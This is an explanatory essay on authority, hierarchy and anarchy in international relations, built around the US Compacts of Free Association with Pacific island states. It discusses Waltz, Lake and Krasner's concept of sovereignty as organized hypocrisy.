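# Hierarchy and authority between states

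## What do authority, hierarchy and anarchy mean between states?

Scholars of international relations usually describe world politics as anarchy, meaning that no government rules over states as each state's government rules over its citizens. Some of them, most notably the American political scientist David Lake, argue that there is hierarchy between some states, in which the weaker state accepts the stronger one's authority as rightful on certain matters in return for order and protection. Much of the disagreement is about what these terms mean, and three small Pacific countries illustrate them well.

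### The Compacts of Free Association

The Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau have about 200,000 people between them, a seat each at the United Nations and no armed forces. The United States took the islands from Japan in the Second World War and administered them as a UN trust territory from 1947. In 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freely Associated States and Issues for Congress* (2024), all three chose free association over becoming an American territory or commonwealth. In free association, a state becomes independent but leaves some of its affairs to a larger state by treaty. These treaties, the Compacts of Free Association, took effect in 1986 for the Marshall Islands and Micronesia and in 1994 for Palau.

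Defense is the main power the islands handed over. Section 311 of the current treaty with Micronesia, in the Government of the Federated States of Micronesia's *The Compact of Free Association* (2003), gives the United States "full authority and responsibility for security and defense matters" there. The United States must defend Micronesia as it would defend itself. It may keep out the armed forces of any third country, a power usually called "strategic denial", and may set up bases under terms set by separate agreements. Section 313, usually called the "defense veto", adds that Micronesia must refrain from anything the United States determines, after consultation, to be incompatible with this role. The 1986 original, in the FSM Legal Information System's *Title Three*, put the Marshall Islands under the same section 311.

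Palau's Compact, which the U.S. Department of the Interior publishes, is stricter than Micronesia's. It closes Palau's territory to all foreign forces except those of the United States and those that the United States invites and controls. It also lets the United States choose land for military sites. If the two governments have not already named a site in a side agreement, Palau may offer one alternative, but it must provide the original site if the United States finds the alternative unacceptable. Micronesia only has to "sympathetically consider" requests for more land.

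The GAO's *Foreign Relations* (2002) found that the strategic denial provisions for Micronesia and the Marshall Islands cover only the islands themselves and 12 miles of sea around each. Radio Free Asia's *Renewal of close US ties good for regional security, Micronesian leaders say* describes strategic denial more broadly, as a right to keep other countries out of the waters between the Philippines and Hawaii.

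Micronesia keeps much of its authority. It governs itself, signs treaties in its own name, and runs its own trade, fisheries and diplomacy. It must consult the United States on foreign affairs, and the United States must consult Micronesia on matters that affect the islands. The United States also needs Micronesia's consent to name it as a party to a formal declaration of war.

The United States can leave a Compact by giving six months' notice. Micronesia or Palau can leave by giving three months' notice after a majority vote in a plebiscite. Yet a vote to leave does not in itself end American control of defense. Micronesia's 2003 text kept the defense provisions in force after such a vote until the Compact's twentieth anniversary. The Government of the Federated States of Micronesia's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America*, signed in 2023, changed "twentieth"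 to "fortieth", which moves the date to 2044. Micronesia could instead terminate the defense provisions directly, which would end the whole Compact. The fortieth-anniversary rule would then no longer keep those provisions in force, but under section 354 Micronesia is still to refrain from whatever the United States finds incompatible with its defense role. In Palau the defense provisions stay in force after a vote to leave until the fiftieth anniversary, also in 2044. Palau's ban on other militaries also survives such a vote. It runs for fifty years and then continues until both governments agree to lift it, so Palau cannot lawfully invite in another navy without American agreement.

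The United States pays for all this. Most of the defense terms have no end date, but the economic assistance is approved for fixed periods, most recently by Congress in March 2024. The Congressional Research Service puts the assistance for fiscal years 2024 to 2043 at about $3.3 billion for Micronesia, $2.3 billion for the Marshall Islands and $0.9 billion for Palau, plus $634 million to keep the American postal service running in all three. The total is $6.5 billion without the postal money, as in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Applauds Renewed Economic Assistance for Compacts of Free Association* (2024), and $7.1 billion with it, as is common in press reports. Micronesia's share consists of $140 million a year in grants, roughly $1,400 a person, and two payments of $250 million each into a trust fund. Citizens of all three countries may also live and work in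 the United States, and about 94,000 do.

### Power, coercion and authority

Power is the ability to get another actor to do what it would not otherwise have done, by any means. Coercion is the exercise of power through threat or force, and it can succeed whether or not the target thinks the demand is rightful. If Palau's government agreed to a port visit by the Chinese navy, and American warships stood offshore until it cancelled, that would be coercion. If instead an American official pointed to section 311 of the Compact, and the Palauan minister conceded that his government never had the right to allow the visit, the United States would have achieved the same result through authority.

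In *Regional hierarchy*, David Lake (2009) defines political authority as rightful rule. The ruler has a right to issue commands, which implies that subordinates have a duty to comply where possible. That duty implies that the ruler has a right to punish those who do not comply. These rights and duties depend on the subordinates' collective acceptance that the ruler may rule. Authority is therefore compatible with coercion, since a ruler with authority may also threaten and punish, and its subordinates will regard at least some of the punishment as deserved.

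The Compact with Micronesia fits the definition well in some places and loosely in others. Section 313 contains both the right to command (the United States "determines") and the duty to comply (Micronesia "shall refrain"). Micronesia may object in person to the American Secretaries of State and Defense, but the United States makes the decision. Disputes over most of the Compact can go to an arbitration board whose rulings bind both sides, but disputes over the defense provisions cannot. The right to punish is harder to find, because the defense provisions name no penalty for disobedience. The United States can end the Compact, after which most aid would continue only by agreement, and it can withhold grants if Micronesia breaks their conditions. To punish a breach of section 313, it would have to use these powers, which the two governments wrote for other purposes.

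Legitimacy here means, as in sociology, the belief among those subject to a rule or a ruler that they ought to obey. Philosophers often use the word to ask whether the ruler deserves obedience, and a population may believe in a ruler who has no good claim on it. For the Compacts, the evidence of belief is scattered and mixed. In 2025 Marshallese officials asked the United States for a larger military presence, as KUAM reported in *Senior U.S. and Marshall Islands officials hold first joint committee meeting*. But in November 2023 Palau's Senate passed a resolution against the permanent deployment of American Patriot missiles, and its president argued that the buildup served American interests more than Palau's. Neither episode shows what most islanders think. Officials can also want American troops for safety or income without believing that they owe the United States obedience.

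Authority also covers only some of a subordinate's actions, and the rest remain the subordinate's own business. In Lake's example, a state might accept an order not to ally with third parties but reject an order to join the dominant state's wars. The Compact with Micronesia draws almost exactly this line. It bans other militaries and requires Washington to get consent before naming Micronesia in a declaration of war.

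In other cases the line between foreign affairs and defense is unclear. In March 2025 the Marshall Islands signed the Treaty of Rarotonga, the South Pacific's agreement against nuclear weapons. In Asia Pacific Report's *Concern US presence could run against Marshall Islands nuclear free treaty* (2025), the journalist Giff Johnson said many people had assumed that the treaty conflicted with American military access under the Compact, though he added that signing was only a first step. The Marshall Islands is responsible for making its own treaties and the United States for defense, but a treaty about nuclear weapons plausibly involves both. If the two governments disagreed, the veto would let the United States decide.

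### Anarchy, and two meanings of hierarchy

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states. An anarchic world can still be peaceful and orderly, with many rules that states follow because it suits them. Kenneth Waltz, who did most to make the idea central to the field, treated anarchy as the feature that distinguishes international from domestic politics.

Lake accepts that there is no world government and that the system as a whole is anarchic, but he denies that every relationship within it must therefore be anarchic. Logicians call that inference the fallacy of division. Even without a common ruler, one state can have authority over another. Such a relationship is a hierarchy, and its degree depends on how many of the subordinate's actions the dominant state has the right to regulate. At one end of the scale, one state has no authority over anything the other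 does, which Lake equates with Westphalian sovereignty, one of several meanings of "sovereignty". At the other end, the subordinate has no right to decide anything for itself. Palau is between the two, highly subordinate in defense but much less so in fisheries.

Other scholars use "hierarchy" more widely. Daase, Deitelhoff and Witt, in *The Elephant in the Room of International Relations*, distinguish a narrow approach, in which states agree by contract to a relation of authority, from a broad one that counts any ranking of states by status, wealth or power. States are mostly born into hierarchies of the broad kind rather than agreeing to them, and research in this vein traces these hierarchies to empire, racism and the international norms that determine who counts as a full member of the system. Palau's income per head is about four times Micronesia's, so Palau ranks well above its neighbour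 in a hierarchy of wealth, but there is no hierarchy between them in the narrow sense because Palau has no right to tell Micronesia what to do.

Whether hierarchy contradicts anarchy depends on what hierarchy means. In the broad sense, it means ranking. Jack Donnelly, whose argument Daase and colleagues take up, points out that anarchy is the absence of a ruler and that ranking states does not give them one, so very unequal states can still live in anarchy. In Lake's narrower sense, hierarchy means that one state has authority over another, and that relation is no longer anarchic. Daase and colleagues criticize both usages. The narrow one assumes consent and legitimacy, which may be missing from much of international politics, and the broad one tends to confuse inequality with rule. The first objection is serious, and critics of the contract theory press it hard. The narrow sense is still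 more useful for working out who may command whom, since differences in wealth or military strength do not settle that.

### Where authority comes from

Lake argues that many scholars missed authority between states, if it exists, because they borrowed a conception of authority from settled legal systems. On this formal-legal conception, an officeholder's authority comes from law that already exists. His example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who went from actor to governor of California, with all the rights of the post, by winning an election that the state's constitution allowed. This conception rules out authority between states by definition, because no law stands above them that could give one state the right to command another.

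Relational authority comes from an exchange in which the ruler provides order and the ruled comply and accept the ruler's right to rule. It does not depend on an earlier law, and it can in principle extend across national borders.

The Compacts combine legal authority with consent. They are law, so an American official who invokes section 313 is making a legal claim. But no higher body imposed that law on the islands. It binds them because they agreed to it, and their agreement was not a formality. In a 1986 ruling that the United Nations circulated, Palau's highest court found that three sections of the proposed Compact conflicted with the nuclear provisions of Palau's constitution. One was section 312, which gives the United States its authority over defense. Palau did not ratify the Compact until 1993.

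Micronesia has undertaken to comply with American decisions that nobody has yet made, on matters that nobody has listed. A sceptic could say that the islands have only signed a contract, and that keeping one's word is not the same as obeying a superior. But a promise this open-ended is a good deal closer to a duty to obey than a promise to lease a harbour, where the state knows what it has promised. The treaty text doesn't show whether Micronesians feel it as a duty.

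### Obedience from fear and obedience from duty

A state's conduct may not answer the question either. American officials told the GAO that by January 2002, fifteen years into the Compacts with Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, the United States had never used its veto or had to deny another country's military access. At least three explanations would predict this record. The island governments may have accepted the American right to decide and stayed within it. They may have feared losing the money, on which both countries depended heavily, and avoided anything that might provoke Washington. Or they may never have wanted to do anything the United States would have minded.

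Micronesia and the Marshall Islands vote with the United States at the United Nations more often than almost all other states do, and their votes are open to the same three readings. Realists, who explain international politics by the distribution of power, would attribute such deference to strong states' ability to force weak ones to obey. But Robert Gilpin, a realist whom Daase and colleagues quote, held that lesser states follow a leading power partly because they accept the "legitimacy and utility" of the order it keeps. Such mixed motives make authority even harder to identify, because Lake defines it by what subordinates believe they owe, while an observer mostly sees what they do. A state that obeys from fear may act exactly like one that obeys from duty for decades.

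## Is international politics anarchic?

Many students of international relations first learn a theory in which the difference between fear and duty hardly matters. Kenneth Waltz set it out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, which explains what states do by their position relative to one another. He wanted to know why states with very different rulers, religions and economies have behaved so similarly for centuries.

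### Waltz's argument

Waltz used "structure" to mean how the units of a political system stand in relation to one another, regardless of their internal characteristics. He defined it by the principle that orders the units, the functions they perform, and the distribution of capabilities among them.

The ordering principle is either hierarchic or anarchic. Inside a country, some offices have a right to command and others have a duty to obey. Waltz held that states have no such rights or duties toward one another. Within a country, a court, a tax office and an army each perform one function and depend on the others for the rest, whereas every state makes laws, raises taxes and sees to its own defense. Because all states perform roughly the same functions, Waltz dropped functions from his account of international politics. The remaining element is capabilities, which vary enormously between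 states. As long as anarchy lasts, the structure changes only when the distribution of capabilities does, which for Waltz mainly meant a change in the number of great powers.

To derive states' behaviour from the structure of international politics, Waltz assumed only that states want to survive. A shopkeeper who fears robbery can call the police, who have a duty to come, but nobody has a duty to help a state that fears invasion. The state has to rely on its own strength and whatever allies it can find. Waltz called this self-help, and in his theory it sets international politics apart from domestic politics. He did not claim that anarchy is bloodier than government. He noted that China's Taiping Rebellion may have killed 20 million people, and that the worst wars of the century after Napoleon took place inside states.

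Self-help in turn makes states resemble one another. One reason is competition, because a state that ignores a rival's better methods risks defeat. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the other major powers copied its general staff. The other reason is socialization, the pressure on newcomers to adopt the habits of established states. Trotsky, the first Soviet commissar for foreign affairs, expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close his department. By 1922 Soviet diplomats were attending an international conference in Genoa, where they signed a treaty with capitalist Germany. This can happen without anyone intending it. Waltz took the idea from microeconomics, in which a market forces firms to cut costs although no firm set out to create the market.

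One of Waltz's two main conclusions is that states balance against power. In a party leadership contest, the losers usually rally to the winner, since losing does not endanger them and they may get a job out of it. But states that are free to choose tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side could destroy them. They can also balance by arming themselves. Waltz meant this as a tendency of the system, and he did not think it could be used to predict what a particular government would do next year.

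The other conclusion is that cooperation has limits, even when every party would gain. Two firms might well sign a deal that splits the profit two to one, but a state that expects the smaller share has to ask whether its partner will spend the difference on weapons. States also worry about specializing, since a country that buys all its grain or artillery shells from abroad depends on the sellers.

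Waltz wrote this with great powers in mind. He thought a theory of international politics based on Malaysia and Costa Rica would be as ridiculous as a theory of oligopoly based on the smallest firms. Costa Rica is an awkward example because it abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has not had one since, and the critics' best evidence comes from countries like it.

### The fallacy of division

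In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) accuses most other scholars of the fallacy that if no state rules all the others, then no state rules any other. A state can have authority over some states without ruling them all, just as a town without a mayor can still have employers with authority over their staff.

How far this undermines Waltz's argument depends on what he meant by anarchy. If he meant only that there is no world government, he was right, but it does not follow that every state must rely on self-help. Micronesia, for example, relies on the United States. If he meant that no state has a right to command any other, self-help follows much more easily. But that is a claim about every pair of states, so the absence of a world government cannot establish it, and one counterexample would refute it. Waltz's own wording is closer to the second meaning. Lake's logic shows only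 that scholars have to look for hierarchy in each relationship between states, not that any exists.

Lake's principal finding was that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defense, relative to their economies, than other states do. Waltz's followers can accept this, since a small ally may simply let a strong power pay for its defense. War is a harder test because the two theories seem to make opposite predictions about it. Waltz expects secondary states to be wary of the strongest power near them, while Lake expects subordinates to follow their dominant state into its wars, even where they have no immediate interest in the fighting and send few troops or none. His example is Latin America, where he says nearly all states followed the United States into both world wars.

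The example is weaker than it looks. Mexico, Argentina and Chile stayed neutral throughout the First World War. In the Second, several governments, including those of Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela, declared war only in February 1945. By then the Allies had decided that states had to declare war by 1 March to be invited to the founding conference of the United Nations. A seat at that conference was reason enough to declare war on a nearly beaten Germany, whether or not a government felt it owed Washington anything. Still, these countries did not balance against the United States either.

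### Is domestic politics so different?

Helen Milner (1991), in *The Assumption of Anarchy in International Relations Theory*, had already questioned whether the sharp line between domestic and international politics, on which Waltz's first element rests, was valid or useful. She also examined what scholars meant by "anarchy".

Some cases blur the line between domestic and international politics. If a government is a body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, some countries go without one for years. In the 1980s Lebanon had a seat at the United Nations while militias and foreign armies held most of its territory. Conversely, the UN Security Council can impose sanctions that every UN member has a legal duty to apply. On this view, a country and the international system differ only in how centralized authority is. Milner proposed combining anarchy with interdependence, which means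 that what one state can achieve depends on what the others do. Political parties and firms are interdependent too, so theories of domestic bargaining might also explain bargaining between states.

Waltz considered and rejected the idea of a continuum between anarchy and hierarchy in 1979. He acknowledged that actual societies mix the two, but argued that two pure types are enough to analyze the mixtures and that adding a category for every mixture would improve the description but weaken the theory. This defense of simplifying is reasonable, but it works better for relations between great powers, which are close to pure anarchy, than for relations between the United States and Palau.

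### Unequal rights and unlike units

In *Sovereign Inequalities and Hierarchy in Anarchy*, Jack Donnelly (2006) applied his point that a ranking of states does not supply a ruler to the practical question of whether the United States is, or is becoming, an empire. He found that most mainstream approaches lacked the concepts to answer it, because they ignored "hierarchy in anarchy" or dismissed it as a contradiction. The article examines the many forms such hierarchy takes, as well as "sovereign inequality", in which states that are all sovereign have different rights.

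The UN Charter gives five states a veto in the Security Council. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the same five keep nuclear weapons and bars every other party from acquiring them. Neither arrangement creates a world government, so international politics remains anarchic, but both contradict Waltz's claim that states are formally equal.

Donnelly's argument is also a problem for Lake, because it means that a scholar can find hierarchies everywhere without refuting Waltz. McConaughey, Musgrave and Nexon (2018) offer probably the best solution in *Beyond anarchy*. They argue that only one kind of ranking, which they call governance hierarchy, challenges the view that states exist under anarchy. This is close to Lake's narrow sense of "hierarchy", so the Compacts, unlike differences in wealth, are evidence against Waltz.

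John Hobson and J. C. Sharman argued in 2005 that hierarchies, and therefore unlike units, have been common in international politics since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. This contradicts the conventional account, in which the world since then has consisted of like units, each sovereign in its own territory. Hobson and Sharman define sovereignty as juridical authority. Religious, racial, socialist and democratic ideas about who should rule whom sustained these hierarchies one after another, and also helped to bring them down. The growth of the United Nations from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now gives a sense of the hierarchies' scale, since a large share of the new members are former colonies.

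A realist can answer that a colony was part of an empire. The British Empire would then count as one unit, with hierarchy inside it and anarchy in its relations with France, so Waltz's theory would still hold. This answer is reasonable for India under the viceroys, but it does not work for Poland or Hungary during the Cold War. Both were legally independent and had their own seats at the United Nations, yet they could not leave the Soviet alliance.

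### The realist reply

Eastern Europe is also the realists' strongest example. After Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Moscow claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger, and most of its allies endorsed the claim, which looked like acceptance of Soviet authority. Then in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would no longer rescue communist governments. By the end of the year communist rule had collapsed or was collapsing in all six of the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies, and in 1991 the pact dissolved. If officials or citizens there had felt a duty to obey Moscow, some obedience should have outlasted the threat of force, but very little did.

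Waltz had made the general point in 1979. He accepted that something like authority appears between states, but thought it soon reduces to a form of capability. On this view, a strong state gives orders because it is strong, and a weak state calls them rightful because that is easier than resisting. The weak state stops calling them rightful when the strong state loses its strength.

Weaker states also defy stronger ones without a prior shift in power when the matter is important enough to them. In 1966 France left NATO's integrated military command and told American forces to leave the country. In 2003 Turkey's parliament voted down a motion that would have let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The United States was far stronger than either country, and both had relied on it for protection for decades.

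Realists can also object that the bargain between a protector and its subordinate is itself anarchic. The United States has promised to defend Micronesia, but no court or police force could make it do so. Micronesia therefore has to worry about whether the United States will keep its promise, and this is the worry that leads states to self-help. Lake answers that a dominant state loses legitimacy with its subordinates if it fails to protect them. That gives it a reason to keep its word, but the reason is self-interest, and realists have never denied that self-interest can sustain a promise for a while.

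In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz distinguished changes in the system from changes of the system. The fall of the Soviet Union was a change in the system, since it altered the number of great powers but left anarchy in place. He expected other states to balance against the United States in time, though he admitted that his theory could not predict when. Other realists doubt that they will. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, whom Daase and colleagues quote, argue that the stronger and more entrenched a leading state is, the less likely others are to balance against it. If they are right, deference to the United States after 1991 does not show that other states accepted its authority, since they may have thought resistance was hopeless.

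This is a strong case, but part of it proves too much. If authority has to survive every loss of power and every conflict with vital interests, there is not much of it inside states either. When the Petrograd garrison mutinied in 1917, the tsar's orders ceased to have any effect within days, but nobody concludes that Russian tsars had never had authority over Russians. Citizens also break laws that they generally accept when enough is at stake. The French and Turkish refusals may even fit Lake's view that authority covers some matters and not others. But he cannot treat every refusal as a sign that the order fell outside the dominant state's authority, or no evidence could count against his view.

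### What would tell the two views apart

To test whether a subordinate state complies because of power or authority, researchers can first establish the limits of the authority from treaties and both governments' statements, then compare responses to orders inside and outside those limits. The two states and the gap in power between them stay the same. If power explains compliance, the subordinate should give way wherever the dominant state cares enough to push and can punish refusal. If authority explains it, the subordinate should accept orders inside the limits even when punishment is unlikely, and resist orders outside them even when obeying would be no more burdensome. The main difficulty is finding orders that matter equally to both sides, since dominant states tend to claim authority over the things they care about most.

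A second comparison holds the order fixed and varies the power to enforce it. In September 1939 the Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, announced that Britain had declared war on Germany and that, as a result, Australia was also at war. Ireland, which still belonged to the Commonwealth, stayed neutral. Ireland was weak and next door to Britain, so Britain could have punished it far more easily than Australia. A theory based only on the power to punish would therefore predict that Ireland, rather than Australia, would follow Britain into the war. The two governments also disagreed about their obligations. Menzies held that the king's declaration bound Australia, while the Irish government had spent much of the 1930s removing the Crown from its constitution.

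This counts against the crudest version of the realist reply, but not against a better one. Australia feared Japan and relied on the Royal Navy, so it had its own reasons to stand by Britain. Ruling out the better version would require a case in which a subordinate state obeyed a burdensome order even though the dominant state could neither punish it for refusing nor reward it for complying. Such cases are probably rare, if only because governments seldom give orders they cannot back up.

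## What is sovereignty, and why call it organized hypocrisy?

In Waltz's theory every state is sovereign, while in Lake's a subordinate state has given up some of its sovereignty. The American political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Sovereignty* (1999), argued that states have never been as sovereign as many scholars suppose. He also thought the word covers several things, and that a state can have some of them without the others.

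### Four meanings of sovereignty

Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as a legally independent equal, which allows a government to sign treaties and join international organizations. Poland had this recognition throughout the Cold War, but for some of that time a Soviet marshal was its minister of defense, and Moscow dictated its institutions. Poland therefore lacked Westphalian sovereignty, which requires that no outside actor have authority inside a state's territory.

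Taiwan is in the opposite position. It governs itself without taking orders from any foreign power, but only about a dozen states recognize its government. The United States is not one of them, although it sells Taiwan weapons and runs an institute in Taipei that does the work of an embassy.

Domestic sovereignty is the authority of a state's own institutions and their ability to control what happens in the country. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had little of it in the 1990s but kept its international recognition. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border, including goods, money, people and diseases. Krasner's example of a state without it is Somalia in the late 1990s. Somalia's Westphalian sovereignty could still be intact as long as no outsider tried to influence how Somalis governed themselves. That reading is generous, because Ethiopian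 troops crossed the border more than once in those years.

Interdependence sovereignty is only about control, while domestic sovereignty is about both control and authority. The other two are mainly about authority, so they matter most for hierarchy between states. In *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, the political scientist Daniel Philpott (2001) doubts that interdependence sovereignty is sovereignty at all, because a government that cannot stop smugglers still has the right to stop them.

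A state can also use one kind of sovereignty to reduce another. Micronesia could sign its Compact because the United States accepted it as a state able to make treaties. In that treaty, Micronesia gave the United States authority over its defense. The members of the European Union did something similar when they agreed to obey a common court.

### A misleading name

The name "Westphalian" comes from the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Krasner thinks its treaties do not support the conventional view that the system of sovereign states began with them. Sweden received its new lands on the Baltic as fiefs of the Holy Roman Empire, with a seat in the Empire's assembly. German princes had to let Catholics in Lutheran territories and Lutherans in Catholic territories worship in their own homes, which limited the princes' control over domestic affairs. France and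 Sweden guaranteed the settlement and so gained a legal pretext for interfering in Germany.

Those who see 1648 as a turning point rely on the German princes' right to make alliances. That right takes up one sentence of the Treaty of Münster, which has 128 provisions, and the princes could not use it against the Emperor. The stronger princes had already been making foreign alliances for a century.

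The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel and the German philosopher Christian Wolff set out the principle of non-intervention in the eighteenth century. Latin American governments championed it in the nineteenth because their states were weak, and the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. Krasner therefore came to prefer the term "Vattelian sovereignty", though "Westphalian sovereignty" is still more common.

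### Where the phrase comes from

Krasner took the idea of organized hypocrisy from Nils Brunsson, an organization theorist who studied local politics in Sweden. Brunsson used "hypocrisy" to mean inconsistency between talk and action. A town council, for example, may answer both to residents who want a new swimming pool and to others who want lower taxes. It can announce the pool to please the first group and leave it out of the budget to please the second. Leaders who depend on groups with incompatible demands often do something like this, even if they are not unusually dishonest.

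In Krasner's version, the hypocrisy is "organized" because the norm lasts: governments profess it for a very long time while regularly violating it. In *Sovereignty*, a review of Krasner's book, the legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury (2000) points out that Brunsson did not rank action above talk. Krasner is more inclined to judge a norm by whether rulers act on it, and much of his critics' argument with him is about whether that is the right test.

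Krasner explains the violations with a distinction from the organization theorists James March and Johan Olsen. Rulers who follow a logic of appropriateness do what they think someone in their position ought to do, while those who follow a logic of consequences do what they think will bring the best results. Krasner accepts that both affect behaviour, but he thinks the logic of consequences usually prevails in international politics.

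Rulers break the rules partly because they want to stay in power, which depends mostly on people at home. Those people may care more about persecuted members of their own religion abroad than about non-intervention. Strong states can also break the rules with few consequences when the victim is weak. Robert Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, quotes the conclusion of Krasner's book that, where rulers hold different norms, "clubs can always be trump".

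International norms also conflict with one another, and no authority above states can decide which should prevail. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and the Western powers endorsed non-intervention in Principle VI and human rights in Principle VII. When Western governments criticized Soviet repression, Moscow could accuse them of violating Principle VI, and they could reply that they were defending Principle VII. When norms conflict like this, a government can nearly always find one that suits its interests.

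### Four ways to compromise sovereignty

Krasner sorts compromises of Westphalian sovereignty by whether both sides enter them voluntarily and whether one side's conduct depends on the other's. He counts an arrangement as voluntary if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

| | Conduct depends on what the other side does | Conduct does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Contract: the Greek loan of 1887 | Convention: the European Convention on Human Rights |
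| **Involuntary** | Coercion: the Treaty of Berlin, 1878 | Imposition: the choice of Greece's king, 1832 |

In a convention, rulers promise to follow certain practices at home and open their conduct to outside scrutiny. The European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953, has a court whose judgments bind its members. Rulings under it led Belgium and Germany to change how they detained people, and Sweden to change its trial procedures. When investigators found that the military regime in Greece had violated human rights, Greece left the Council of Europe before the other members could expel it. The other members did not start mistreating their own citizens in response, which illustrates Krasner's claim that compliance with a convention does not depend on what others do.

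Many international conventions compromise a state's sovereignty very little. By September 1987 the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments, while the United States had ratified six. Few of these agreements had a serious enforcement procedure, so a repressive government could sign them and carry on as before.

The Greek loan of 1887 was a contract. Lenders to a government cannot rely on a court to make it repay, as lenders to a shopkeeper can. Greece had already defaulted on a loan from 1832 and had struggled to borrow for decades. To obtain new loans, it pledged revenues that included customs duties and the profits of state monopolies on salt, matches and playing cards. The agreement also let the lenders set up a company to supervise those revenues. Greece gave up some control over its finances, which made the lenders more confident of being repaid.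 Neither side had much reason to keep the agreement if the other did not.

Greece's next concession is harder to classify. Greece lost a war against the Ottoman Empire in 1897 and could pay neither the indemnity nor its foreign debts. Germany and France pressed for an international commission, with one member from each major power, to control the revenues that would pay for both. Greece agreed once it was clear it could not borrow otherwise. Krasner treats this as a contract too, although one member of the Greek parliament said it suspended the country's independence.

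Whether a deal is voluntary depends on what happens if the weaker side refuses. When a bank declines to lend, the borrower is left where it was. But a powerful state may be able to take away the status quo as an option, so that the weaker state is better off signing than refusing, but worse off than before the negotiations began. Krasner counts this as coercion. A treaty's text often doesn't show which kind of deal it was, and even a coerced state may sign gratefully.

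Krasner's example of coercion is the Treaty of Berlin. In 1878 the European powers made religious equality a condition of recognizing new Balkan states, including Serbia and Montenegro. The new states' leaders would have preferred unconditional recognition, but they had some room to bargain and could hope to evade the terms later. Romania, which faced similar terms, made most of its Jews apply for citizenship individually, and the great majority still lacked it in 1914.

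In imposition, the weaker side cannot refuse. In 1832 Britain, France and Russia decided that Greece would be a monarchy and chose as its king Otto, the teenage second son of the King of Bavaria. The Greek revolutionaries had little money and had been fighting among themselves. Krasner also counts as imposition the minority treaty that the victors of the First World War made Poland sign in 1919. Poland had to provide primary schooling in minority languages where enough people spoke them, and could not hold elections on Saturdays, the Jewish Sabbath. The victors accepted no such obligations for the Irish or for Black Americans.

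Krasner seems to overstate the case when he says the alternative for Poland's leaders was to have no state at all. By the time they signed, Poland had a government, an army and recognition from the main Allies. Poland's leaders were weak, but Krasner treats coercion and imposition as points on a continuum, and Poland looks closer to the middle of it than Greece in 1832.

### How often do states violate sovereignty?

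Krasner acknowledges that he chose most of his cases because sovereignty was compromised in them. Those cases alone do not show that violation is normal. To address this problem, he also examines the major peace settlements from Westphalia in 1648 to the Dayton agreement on Bosnia in 1995, and finds that every one violated the autonomy of some state.

Philpott is not persuaded, because he suspects that the violations Krasner cites might look small beside a count of all the states that have existed since 1648, the matters each has governed and the years in which it governed them without interference. He also notes that some violations changed little in practice, such as minority treaties that hardly affected how governments treated minorities. Peace settlements are also an odd sample, because they come when victors can dictate to losers.

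This objection defeats the claim that sovereignty is usually a fiction, but Krasner doesn't need that claim. A norm can be an organized hypocrisy if rulers usually respect it but break it when the stakes are high enough. He also says that rulers have usually honoured international legal sovereignty and have treated Westphalian sovereignty as much more provisional. Philpott's criticism is a more serious problem for Krasner's explanation. To show that rulers care more about consequences than norms, Krasner would also have to examine why they left other states alone in the cases where they did.

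Kingsbury also points out that the European Convention on Human Rights seems to have changed how governments behave. If that institution can have such effects, he asks, "why not sovereignty?" Krasner argues that the Convention's members were already committed to its principles, and that countries with shaky democratic records, above all Germany, supported it most strongly. But a ruler who signs because of a principle is at least partly following a logic of appropriateness.

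### Can a broken norm still make a state?

Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what actors are and what they want, have a deeper objection. They see sovereignty as a constitutive rule, one that creates an activity, as the rules of chess create the game. Without shared ideas about what a state is and may do, there would be no states whose sovereignty others could violate.

Krasner argues that a state can break the rules of sovereignty and still count as a state, whereas a player who moves a bishop straight ahead is no longer playing chess. For example, when a government lets foreign bondholders run part of its finances, other governments understand what it has done and continue to treat it as a state.

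Philpott agrees that international politics differs from chess in this respect, but he thinks informal basketball is a better comparison. Players foul each other constantly, but a foul is possible only because there are rules. Likewise, an invasion can be called a violation only because there is a rule against it. He complains that Krasner can explain "hypocrisy, but not why it has been organized", since a norm that rulers merely found convenient might have disappeared at some point in 350 years.

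Keohane, a leading theorist of international institutions, is more sympathetic and regards *Sovereignty* as Krasner's best book. He agrees that power and interests explain most of what governments do. But Krasner defines authority as a mutually recognized right to act, and Keohane points out that such a right depends on people's beliefs. Krasner, whom most scholars class as a realist, therefore relies on a constructivist idea. Constitutive norms also provide common knowledge, which even selfish governments need to coordinate. For example, a bank that lends to a finance minister has to know that the next government and foreign courts will regard the debt as the country's.

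By 2013 Krasner was arguing that the hypocrisy lasts because leaders find the norms of sovereignty useful for coordination and hard to replace. His evidence was how governments decide which states to recognize. When European powers gave up their colonies, they recognized many new states whose governments barely controlled their territory, because they needed somebody there to make agreements with. Russia recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, to weaken Georgia. If governments took the rules of statehood for granted, Krasner reasoned, their decisions about recognition would follow those rules much more closely.

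This argument explains why governments apply the rules selectively. It answers the constructivists less well, because replacing statehood would be difficult mainly when everyone already expects to deal with states. Similarly, Russia could use recognition against Georgia only because states already attached meaning to it.

The basketball comparison also mixes two kinds of rule. Some rules determine what counts as a team or a basket, and others forbid pushing. Recognition is like the first kind because it helps determine what counts as a state, while non-intervention is more like the rule against pushing. Philpott therefore has the better argument about international legal sovereignty, but Krasner has the better one about Westphalian sovereignty, since states have lacked it for decades and remained states.

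### A broken rule or a transferred right

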